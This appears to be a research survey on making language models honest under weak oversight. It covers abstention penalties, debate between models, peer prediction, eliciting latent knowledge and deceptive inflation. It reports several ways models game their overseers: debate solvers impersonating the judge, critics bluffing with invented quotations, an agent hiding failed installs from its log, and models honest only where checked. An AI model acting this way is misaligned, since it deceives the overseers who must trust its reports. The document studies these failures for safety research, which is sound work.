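*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested whether telling models the penalty for an error is enough to make them hold back when they should. The eleven models tested included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. The prompt included the option to answer "I don't know", the scoring rule and an instruction to maximize expected score. The penalty for an error was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and a control prompt stated no penalty.

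The penalties had little effect on how often the models abstained. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the answers wrong. At a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On grade-school mathematics, abstentions stayed close to zero. The partial exception was graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% at 100 points.

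In one transcript, for example, DeepSeek-V3 was working on an ambiguous question about two salaries, with a penalty of 5 points. It noted the ambiguity and the penalty and wrote that the safest course was to say "I don't know", but then gave the wrong answer, 99,076.92.

The models got 85 to 96% of the grade-school problems right, so they had little reason to abstain when the penalty was 1 point. Their behavior at penalties of 25 and 100 points is much harder to justify.

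Newer models respond to stated penalties, but not enough. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

### Penalties in training

The alternative is to put the penalty into the training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with L = 1. Their reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared this reward with one that gave −1 for abstentions as well as errors.

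The training method samples a group of answers to each question and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Under the right-or-wrong reward, "I don't know" and a false answer both get −1, so training favors neither over the other. Under the three-way reward, "I don't know" scores above average when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and below average when it contains more right ones. This is Chow's 50% threshold, with the model's success rate on the question used in place of its confidence.

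The table gives the results for Llama on CRAG when it could also read retrieved documents.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward halved the errors and lowered accuracy by less than four points. The model trained with the three-way reward also abstained largely where it should. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly 15.5% of the time, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

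Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, and report that 0 gave the best "truthfulness". Their truthfulness score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same as the average three-way reward, so this result gives developers little help in choosing a value. In a more informative test, they sampled 256 answers to each training question, marked the question as unknown if none was correct, and then rewarded the model for abstaining on the marked questions. This did slightly worse than the plain three-way reward. They suspect that the fixed list of unknown questions went out of date as the model learned.

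Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5 to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones. The model with a penalty of 10 went through a phase of declining 97% of the easy puzzles, then went back to answering most of them while still declining the hard ones. It had evidently learned which puzzles it could solve. (At a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.)

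In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered correct answers by only about a point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then declined 34% of the problems and got about 63% right. Judging by the model trained without a penalty, it would have solved roughly three quarters of the problems it declined. Declining them is still consistent with a penalty of 10, which makes an answer worth giving only above 91% confidence.

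A question that one model declines can also be passed to another. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the most cautious model first, then to progressively less cautious ones whenever a model abstained. This solved 90.0% of the problems with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. A majority vote over sixteen answers from the least cautious model solved 91.1%.

Training a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states, as Kalai and colleagues would like, proved harder. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training and stated it in each prompt, the model's abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. They also trained a model to state its confidence, using a reward for correctness with a Brier-style term, and applied Chow's threshold to the stated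 confidence. This model matched Reinforced Hesitation when errors carried no penalty but scored lower whenever they did.

Training can also fail if the model almost never abstains to begin with. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found that Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model, said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of MATH problems before training. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no abstentions to reward, and afterwards the model never abstained. They addressed this by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". The model then abstained on 39% of the problems, but its correct answers fell to 35%, from 46% before any training. These figures are rough because they come from a test set of about a hundred questions.

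### One confidence for each claim

A biography or a medical explanation may contain thirty claims, and declining to write it because two are doubtful would be unreasonable. Liu and Wang therefore trained their model to state its confidence in each claim. Their method, CURE, trains confidence and accuracy separately.

One method for training confidence takes a list of claims the model has written and checks each claim against search results. Another model then rewrites the stated confidences to fit the findings, without changing the claims. The first model is then trained to prefer the corrected list to the original. Since both lists make the same claims, it can learn only from the difference in confidence.

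The training reward for accuracy is z − 0.6 for each claim, where z is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. A correct claim adds 0.4 to the reward and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward when the model is more than 60% sure of it. This is Chow's rule again, with L = 1.5. The accuracy reward doesn't apply to the words and numbers that express confidence.

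Liu and Wang separated the two because a combined reward with a Brier term had failed. About 95% of the model's stated confidences ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were correct. One reason they give is that correct claims became more common during training, so high confidence was usually safe. The other is that the training method compared whole answers containing different claims, and differences in how many claims were correct outweighed differences in how well the confidences matched correctness. Under a proper scoring rule, a model maximizes its expected score by stating its true confidence, but training may not teach it to do so.

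CURE raised the share of correct claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%, compared with 47.1% for an earlier method that rewarded factuality without confidence. The stated confidences improved less. On FactBench, a set of varied user questions, a correct claim received a higher confidence than an incorrect one about 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the original model and 50% for chance. On biographies, the original model's word probabilities separated correct from incorrect claims slightly better than CURE's stated confidences. A user who drops every claim below 0.8 will therefore still see some false claims and lose some true ones.

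### The need for a right answer

Computing any reward in this family requires knowing whether the answer was correct. Chow's rule needs this to apply the penalty, and the Brier score needs it to set z. Wei and colleagues used questions with known answers. Mohamadi and colleagues used puzzles and problems with known solutions, and they name tasks without exact verification as future work.

CURE comes closest to dealing with claims that the overseer can't settle, but handles them awkwardly. When the search results are inconclusive, Liu and Wang have the confidence set to about 0.5. A model that correctly remembers an obscure fact would then learn to give it a 50% chance of being true because the search engine found nothing. Its stated confidence would depend on what the overseer can check, which this view is meant to prevent.

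For unverifiable claims, the view depends on a model that learns to consult its own confidence on checkable questions continuing to do so where nobody can check. It is reasonable to hope for this, because using one habit everywhere may be simpler than learning when to drop it, and evidence on whether it happens is starting to appear. The reward can't ensure it, because a model that is honest only about checkable claims would earn the same score as one that is honest about everything.

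## The view that other models can check what the overseer cannot

An overseer that can't check a claim alone may be able to check it with help from a second model. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model submits a change to a large program, and a second model reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer objects to a step that calls a library, the first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the documentation doesn't match the version in use. The overseer can look up the version number even though it could not have read the whole change.

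An opposing model can help check claims like "this program is correct", which usually have no certificate because a certificate has to settle the whole claim. The opponent only has to settle the point where the two models disagree. If the program contains an error, a model that knows as much as the one that wrote the program is well placed to find it. Its objection also gives the overseer new information, which adjusting the reward cannot do. The opponent also improves whenever the model does, which can't be expected of a human checker.

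Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models this way in 2018, and they had a mathematical reason to think it could help a judge settle claims too hard to check directly. To check directly that White can force a win from some chess position, a judge would have to consider every reply Black could make, then every answer to each reply, and so on. But if two perfect players disagree about the claim, they can play the game out, and the judge only has to see who wins. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with a modest amount of computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many games of this kind. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and much of the later theory deals with debaters who don't.

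### Debate and consultancy

In most experiments, two models debate a question, with one assigned to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. In each round, both models read the earlier rounds and then write their arguments at the same time. After a fixed number of rounds, a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. A debater wins if the judge picks its answer, so it gains by exposing its opponent's false claims.

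Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. They assign the model the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, so a judge that guesses is right 50% of the time, as in a debate. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, treats consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model makes its case unopposed.

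A dishonest consultant might say nothing so that the judge has to guess and is wrong half the time. The judge can counter this because it can see which answer the consultant is supposed to defend. If the consultant doesn't defend that answer, the judge can pick the other one, since an honest consultant would have had evidence to offer. This wouldn't work on a question where even an honest consultant had little evidence.

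### Stories the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the clearest experiment on a mixture of checkable and unverifiable claims. They asked questions about science-fiction stories, several thousand words long, that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked quotations that exactly matched the text as verified and all others as unverified. The researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations. For anything else, such as what a quotation meant or what had happened just before it, the judge could rely only on what the debaters said.

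An opponent can make some of those other claims checkable. Suppose one debater says that the captain never found out about the sabotage. No single quotation could prove this, because it is a claim about the whole story. But if it is false, the other debater can quote the sentence in which the first mate tells the captain.

Each debate lasted three rounds. Debaters had 150 words per argument and consultants had 300, so the judge read about the same amount either way. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote sixteen versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. These are the shares of questions that the judges got right:

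| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed more than half of the gap between guessing and reading.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. This is good evidence for the view, since training against a judge also makes models more persuasive. However, these models became more persuasive mainly by choosing among several drafts, which is a much weaker pressure than training.

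Debate can also help people who already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, who switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies and 8.6% of their debates. Among skeptics, debate's advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

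### Judges that lack skill

The judge in the story experiment lacked only the story. A judge that has all the evidence but can't follow it is a harder and probably more important case.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions and questions about texts hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but they acknowledge that this is a weak comparison because half the consultants argue for a wrong answer. A more informative comparison is with a judge that answers alone. Debate was clearly better on the hidden texts, but on the other tasks, judges weaker than the debaters did only slightly better with a debate, or no better.

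Much of the gain in the story experiment, then, probably came from the quotations, which gave the judge facts it didn't have and which a program had already checked. In a mathematics problem, the judge already has the facts but may not be able to follow an argument about them.

Kenton and colleagues also got a more encouraging result in their 2024 study when they let one debater choose which side to defend, as a model chooses its own answer in real training. When the debater chose the wrong side, the judge noticed much more often than in open consultancy, where a lone consultant makes the choice. They also suspect that judge models have had plenty of practice answering questions but very little judging debates. If so, training the judges could help.

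### Training with an opponent

None of these experiments trained the debaters against the judge, and weak judges tend to fail under such training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics using a model's verdicts as the reward. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Zhou's explanation is that a judge shown a proposed answer rates how plausible it looks.

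*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a benefit from training debaters, but it used stories hidden from the judge and assigned the sides in advance. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate training on open-ended, competition-style mathematics problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained one Gemini model to play both a solver, which writes a solution, and a critic, which writes a short critique of it. A smaller model, which stays fixed, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

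The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% when the judge had a critic and at 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small and comes from four training runs with a critic and three without.

The more important difference appeared after the peak. Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer who doesn't have the answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that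 keeps accuracy near its peak is much more useful than the two-point difference alone would indicate.

The critic's behavior was less encouraging. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Even then, training on the reward led the critic to almost stop conceding that solutions were correct, although its prompt told it to confirm the correct ones.

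Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, inventing direct quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The judge could have checked these claims against the problem and the solution, which it had been given, but it checked poorly and believed them. A quotation checker like the one in the story experiment would have caught the invented quotations. When the solver was allowed to reply, its accuracy rose nearly to the level it had reached with the normal judge, although its replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

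In a shorter account, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that bluffing by the critic doesn't matter much in itself. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. Developers would keep only the solver's first answer, so all that matters is whether the solver ends up honest and correct. This is a fair defense if the judge can see through most of the bluffs. If it can't, true claims that are easy to attack will get less reward than they should, and the solver may learn to avoid them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also recognize a drawback of the 150-word limit, which is that a critic may need more space to explain a subtle mistake.

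Kenton and colleagues compare their findings with a more mixed result from Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The results might differ because Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems before training, or because its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. Rising accuracy doesn't show that the judge is sound, since a solver can improve while its judge is getting worse.

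Even a critic with access to the correct verdicts can have trouble convincing a judge of them. The DeepMind team trained such a critic. It learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

Also, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems in these experiments by itself. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks with no verifiable answer.

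### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a judge benefits from a critic. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without training any of the models. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged. The critic could side with the proposer, and the consultant in the comparison defended its own answer, so neither had to argue for an answer it would otherwise reject.

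They measured the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had done their own checking.

| Stronger model / judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Debate |
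|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

(With a simpler prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points.)

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated its objections as something to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize what it had read instead of checking the objections. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, these five pairs can't show which one matters more. Where debate helped, its main effect was that judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers.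 Rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

In a later update that adds mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) concludes that the judge has to be above a certain level of capability. This is awkward for the view, because the overseers who understand least are the ones it promises to help most. An overseer doesn't need to know the answer, but it must be able to tell a good objection from a bad one.

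### Flaws that nobody can find

In the cases so far, the opponent has known where the false claim fails, but sometimes it won't. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems and had some success in countering the tricks that dishonest debaters used. One trick was to say something ambiguous early on and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. They responded with cross-examination. In a debate between models, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it has to commit to a meaning or risk contradicting the debater's later account.

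They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody can feasibly find its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime can claim that it has no factor below some number X and no factor above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, it would have to know something about where the factors are, which nobody can feasibly work out. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range into smaller pieces, and the claim about almost every piece that the judge inspects will be true.

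Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a real judge, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is hard. They worry more about a general method that worked on every physics question they were studying. A debater defending an answer that may be false picks a related subclaim that would support the answer if true, and that is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that subclaim, then repeats the process with others. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The argument therefore almost certainly rests on a false premise, but the debater doesn't know which one it is.

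The honest debater can only reply that there is probably a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is completely correct, and the judge can't tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find its flaws, or robust enough to survive a few of them. They believe many important decisions don't have arguments like that.

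A model may correctly identify a plan as dangerous based on thousands of similar plans and still be unable to point to the faulty step in an argument for it. This seems more worrying than the critics' use of capital letters, because better judges and better rules wouldn't solve it.

### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with a version of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach something that a person can judge. The prover gains if it names the right direction and loses if it names the wrong one, in proportion to the size of the estimator's error. (Until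 the last round, the estimator's own next set of probabilities stands in for the truth.)

Suppose the prover offers four subclaims, and both models know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can reject the conclusion and still give each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says "too low", it gains 0.25 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. On average that is

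0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

The prover therefore gains nothing from a flaw that nobody can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, some estimator using a comparable amount of computing can hold it to roughly this result. The computing required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so the prover must use only a few at a time.

They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, because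 ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%.

If an argument is too unstable, the estimator can defeat it by slightly doubting everything. The prover then loses even when its claim is true, so this method also leaves some truths unrewarded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on such unstable arguments. Even for stable arguments, the proof guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256, which could be hard for a training procedure to detect.

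The theory's main theorem also contained an error, caused by the original definition of stability, until the July 2026 version corrected it. There is hardly any evidence from practice. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play the two roles and found that neither learned much. The provers often wrote subclaims that had little to do with the original claim, and the paper didn't test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that the method is hard to get working with small models, but it is weak evidence about whether the idea is sound.

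### Scoring answers against other answers

Debate needs a judge who can check something in the end. Peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest answers from crowds, needs no check at all. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely a second model is to give the answer it gave, first without help and then after reading the first model's answer. The first model's score is

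log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer).

A model therefore scores well if its answer helps predict what others say. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, and the second model has answered 1947. The expert might at first give that answer a 1% chance. If the first model answers "in the 1940s" and the expert raises the chance to 10%, the first model scores log 10, or about 2.3. If it answers "1947" and the expert raises the chance to 50%, it scores log 50, or about 3.9. "I don't know" leaves the chance at 1% and scores zero. The most specific answer scores highest, and no one has to check when the bridge opened.

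The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive, and trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In their evaluations, ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

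The method's guarantee assumes a shared prior, meaning that all the models and experts agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. Under this assumption, if the other models report what they believe, each model does best by doing the same, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues admit that the assumption is unrealistic. They prove that an approximate version of the result holds without it if the pools of models and experts are large and both represent the same range of views.

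But the method rewards a model for reporting its beliefs, which may be false. If every model has learned the same myth from the same web pages, the myth predicts the others' answers very well, and a model that has learned the correct answer may score higher by repeating the myth. Adding more models helps only if some of them learned something different.

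## The view that models will exploit whatever goes unchecked

Certificates, penalties for wrong answers and debates all end with an overseer checking something. Skeptics argue that training with any of them also teaches the model what the overseer can check. Such a model can give true answers where the overseer would catch a false one, and whatever answers earn the most reward elsewhere. It would earn at least as much reward as an honest model, so developers could not detect the problem from the reward.

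### The human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each sequence of actions it could take, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate highest. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can be rated as highly as one that stops a thief.

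A model that correctly predicts the video from a tampered camera must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The developers therefore add a second part, called the reporter, which uses this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer. For example, they might have a weak AI run the vault, so that any attempt at tampering is obvious.

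Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The direct translator reports where the model represents the diamond as being. The human simulator predicts what a person who saw the video would believe and gives that as its answer. In the training cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

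Mistakes in the training answers make this worse. If a person wrongly labels the diamond as safe, the human simulator scores well by reproducing the mistake, while the direct translator scores worse for answering correctly.

Christiano and colleagues thought training might well produce a reporter that translates instead of a human simulator, since the model has already inferred what is going on, but they had no argument that it must. They also thought it sensible to add more cameras and ask people to look harder, but they didn't want to depend on these measures against a system that searches for plans that look good.

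Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this worry in theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns from the labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

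Their results depend on when the evaluator makes mistakes. If it makes mistakes during training in a pattern the model can learn, every agent that gets the highest possible reward in every situation is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may still produce a simulator, provided the training procedure doesn't favor any of the agents that do perfectly in training over the others.

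The result about perfect training feedback is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that developers can't rule out a simulator from the reward alone, but real training is more likely to produce some solutions than others because they are easier to find. The result about mistakes seems more worrying in practice, because overseers often make systematic mistakes. For example, the judge in Google DeepMind's debate experiments favored long critiques. However, the theorem applies only to a model that gets the highest possible reward everywhere, which no real model does.

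*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using the model's ability to predict its evaluator. Developers would train the model under oversight of varying quality, tell it the quality as part of the input, and in deployment ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. A model that correctly extrapolated to this evaluator would then tell the truth. But training includes no ideal evaluator, so developers would still rely on the model to generalize well to cases they can't check.

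### When the best-looking policy isn't the best

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what a model must be doing if it isn't the best but looks best to evaluators who see only part of its work. Let G be the true value of everything that happened, and G_obs the value an evaluator expects after seeing the visible part. A policy π is a way of behaving, and J(π) and J_obs(π) are the averages of G and G_obs when the model follows it. With enough comparisons, ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback selects the policy with the highest J_obs, although the developers want the one with the highest J.

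An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate what happened:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for the averages of these errors under a policy, and π* for a policy that is truly best. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behavior by comparison with π*:

- Deceptive inflation means Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). The policy looks better than π*, and evaluators overestimate it by more.
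- Overjustification means Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The policy leaves evaluators less to underestimate, but it is worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting going over last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their theorem assumes that the evaluator always sees the same thing when the same thing happens. If π* is truly best but doesn't look best, and π_obs looks best but isn't truly best, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

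This follows because J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ for any policy. Compared with π*, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger. π_obs must therefore have a higher Ē⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower Ē⁻, which is overjustification.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers adds 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5.

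If CUDA installs successfully half the time, trying it openly is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average. The evaluator also estimates 3.5, because the log shows whatever happened. Trying it with errors suppressed is worth only 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, but when it fails, the log shows only the drivers. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or hidden a failure, which is worth −5. An evaluator who finds these equally likely expects −2, which is better than the −4 of an open failure. The evaluator therefore estimates that suppressing errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, and training selects it. This is deceptive inflation, since the evaluator overestimates the policy by 1.5.

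A more suspicious evaluator would solve the problem here, because once the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, suppressing errors no longer looks better than failing openly. But suspicion also harms honest agents. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, for a value of 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure of a hidden failure values the log from that policy at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to prove that it isn't hiding a failure, which is called overjustification. In this example, if the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes training select the best policy.

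The log that mentions only the drivers works like an unverifiable claim, and the more suspicious the evaluator is, the less credit it gets. If it gets too much credit, the agent hides failures, and if it gets too little, the agent avoids an honest log that happens to look bad.

An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would avoid both problems, because J_obs would then equal J. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. They also tried correcting the training for what the evaluator couldn't see, assuming they knew the evaluator's beliefs. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected training found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The corrected training failed on the CUDA example in which installation succeeds 50% of the time. A successful installation leaves the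 same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback couldn't show which of the two the evaluator preferred.

### Errors that survive review

A model can also end up exploiting its overseer without having any internal representation of the overseer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about AI agents that do safety research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss, even if the agents aren't trying to mislead anyone.

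Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training removes nine tenths of the errors that reviewers catch and none of the others, leaving 8 that they catch and 20 that they miss. Reviewers now miss 71% of the errors instead of 20%. Counting only the errors found in review would suggest a tenfold improvement, but total errors have fallen less than fourfold, from 100 to 28. Training can also increase the number of missed errors, because it rewards whatever convinces reviewers, including mistakes.

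Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make errors unlike the ones people make, which reviewers aren't used to looking for. Agents that share training data or a reward model may also share blind spots, so a second agent could easily miss the first one's errors. Shared blind spots are a problem for debate too.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that in most fields, later experiments expose errors that reviewers missed. Their argument matters most where later evidence doesn't come or comes too late. In the case they consider, developers might find out that a safety assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous system.

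### If the model doesn't know what the overseer can check

A model can deliberately exploit its overseer's weak points only if it knows where they are. Roger (2024) uses this in *Open consultancy* to argue that developers can let even an untrusted model choose which answer to defend. The model picks an answer and writes a justification for it, and its reward is the probability a judge assigns to that answer. After training, developers use the answer the model picks. If the truth is easier to argue for, a model that maximizes this reward picks the truth, even if it would prefer to deceive.

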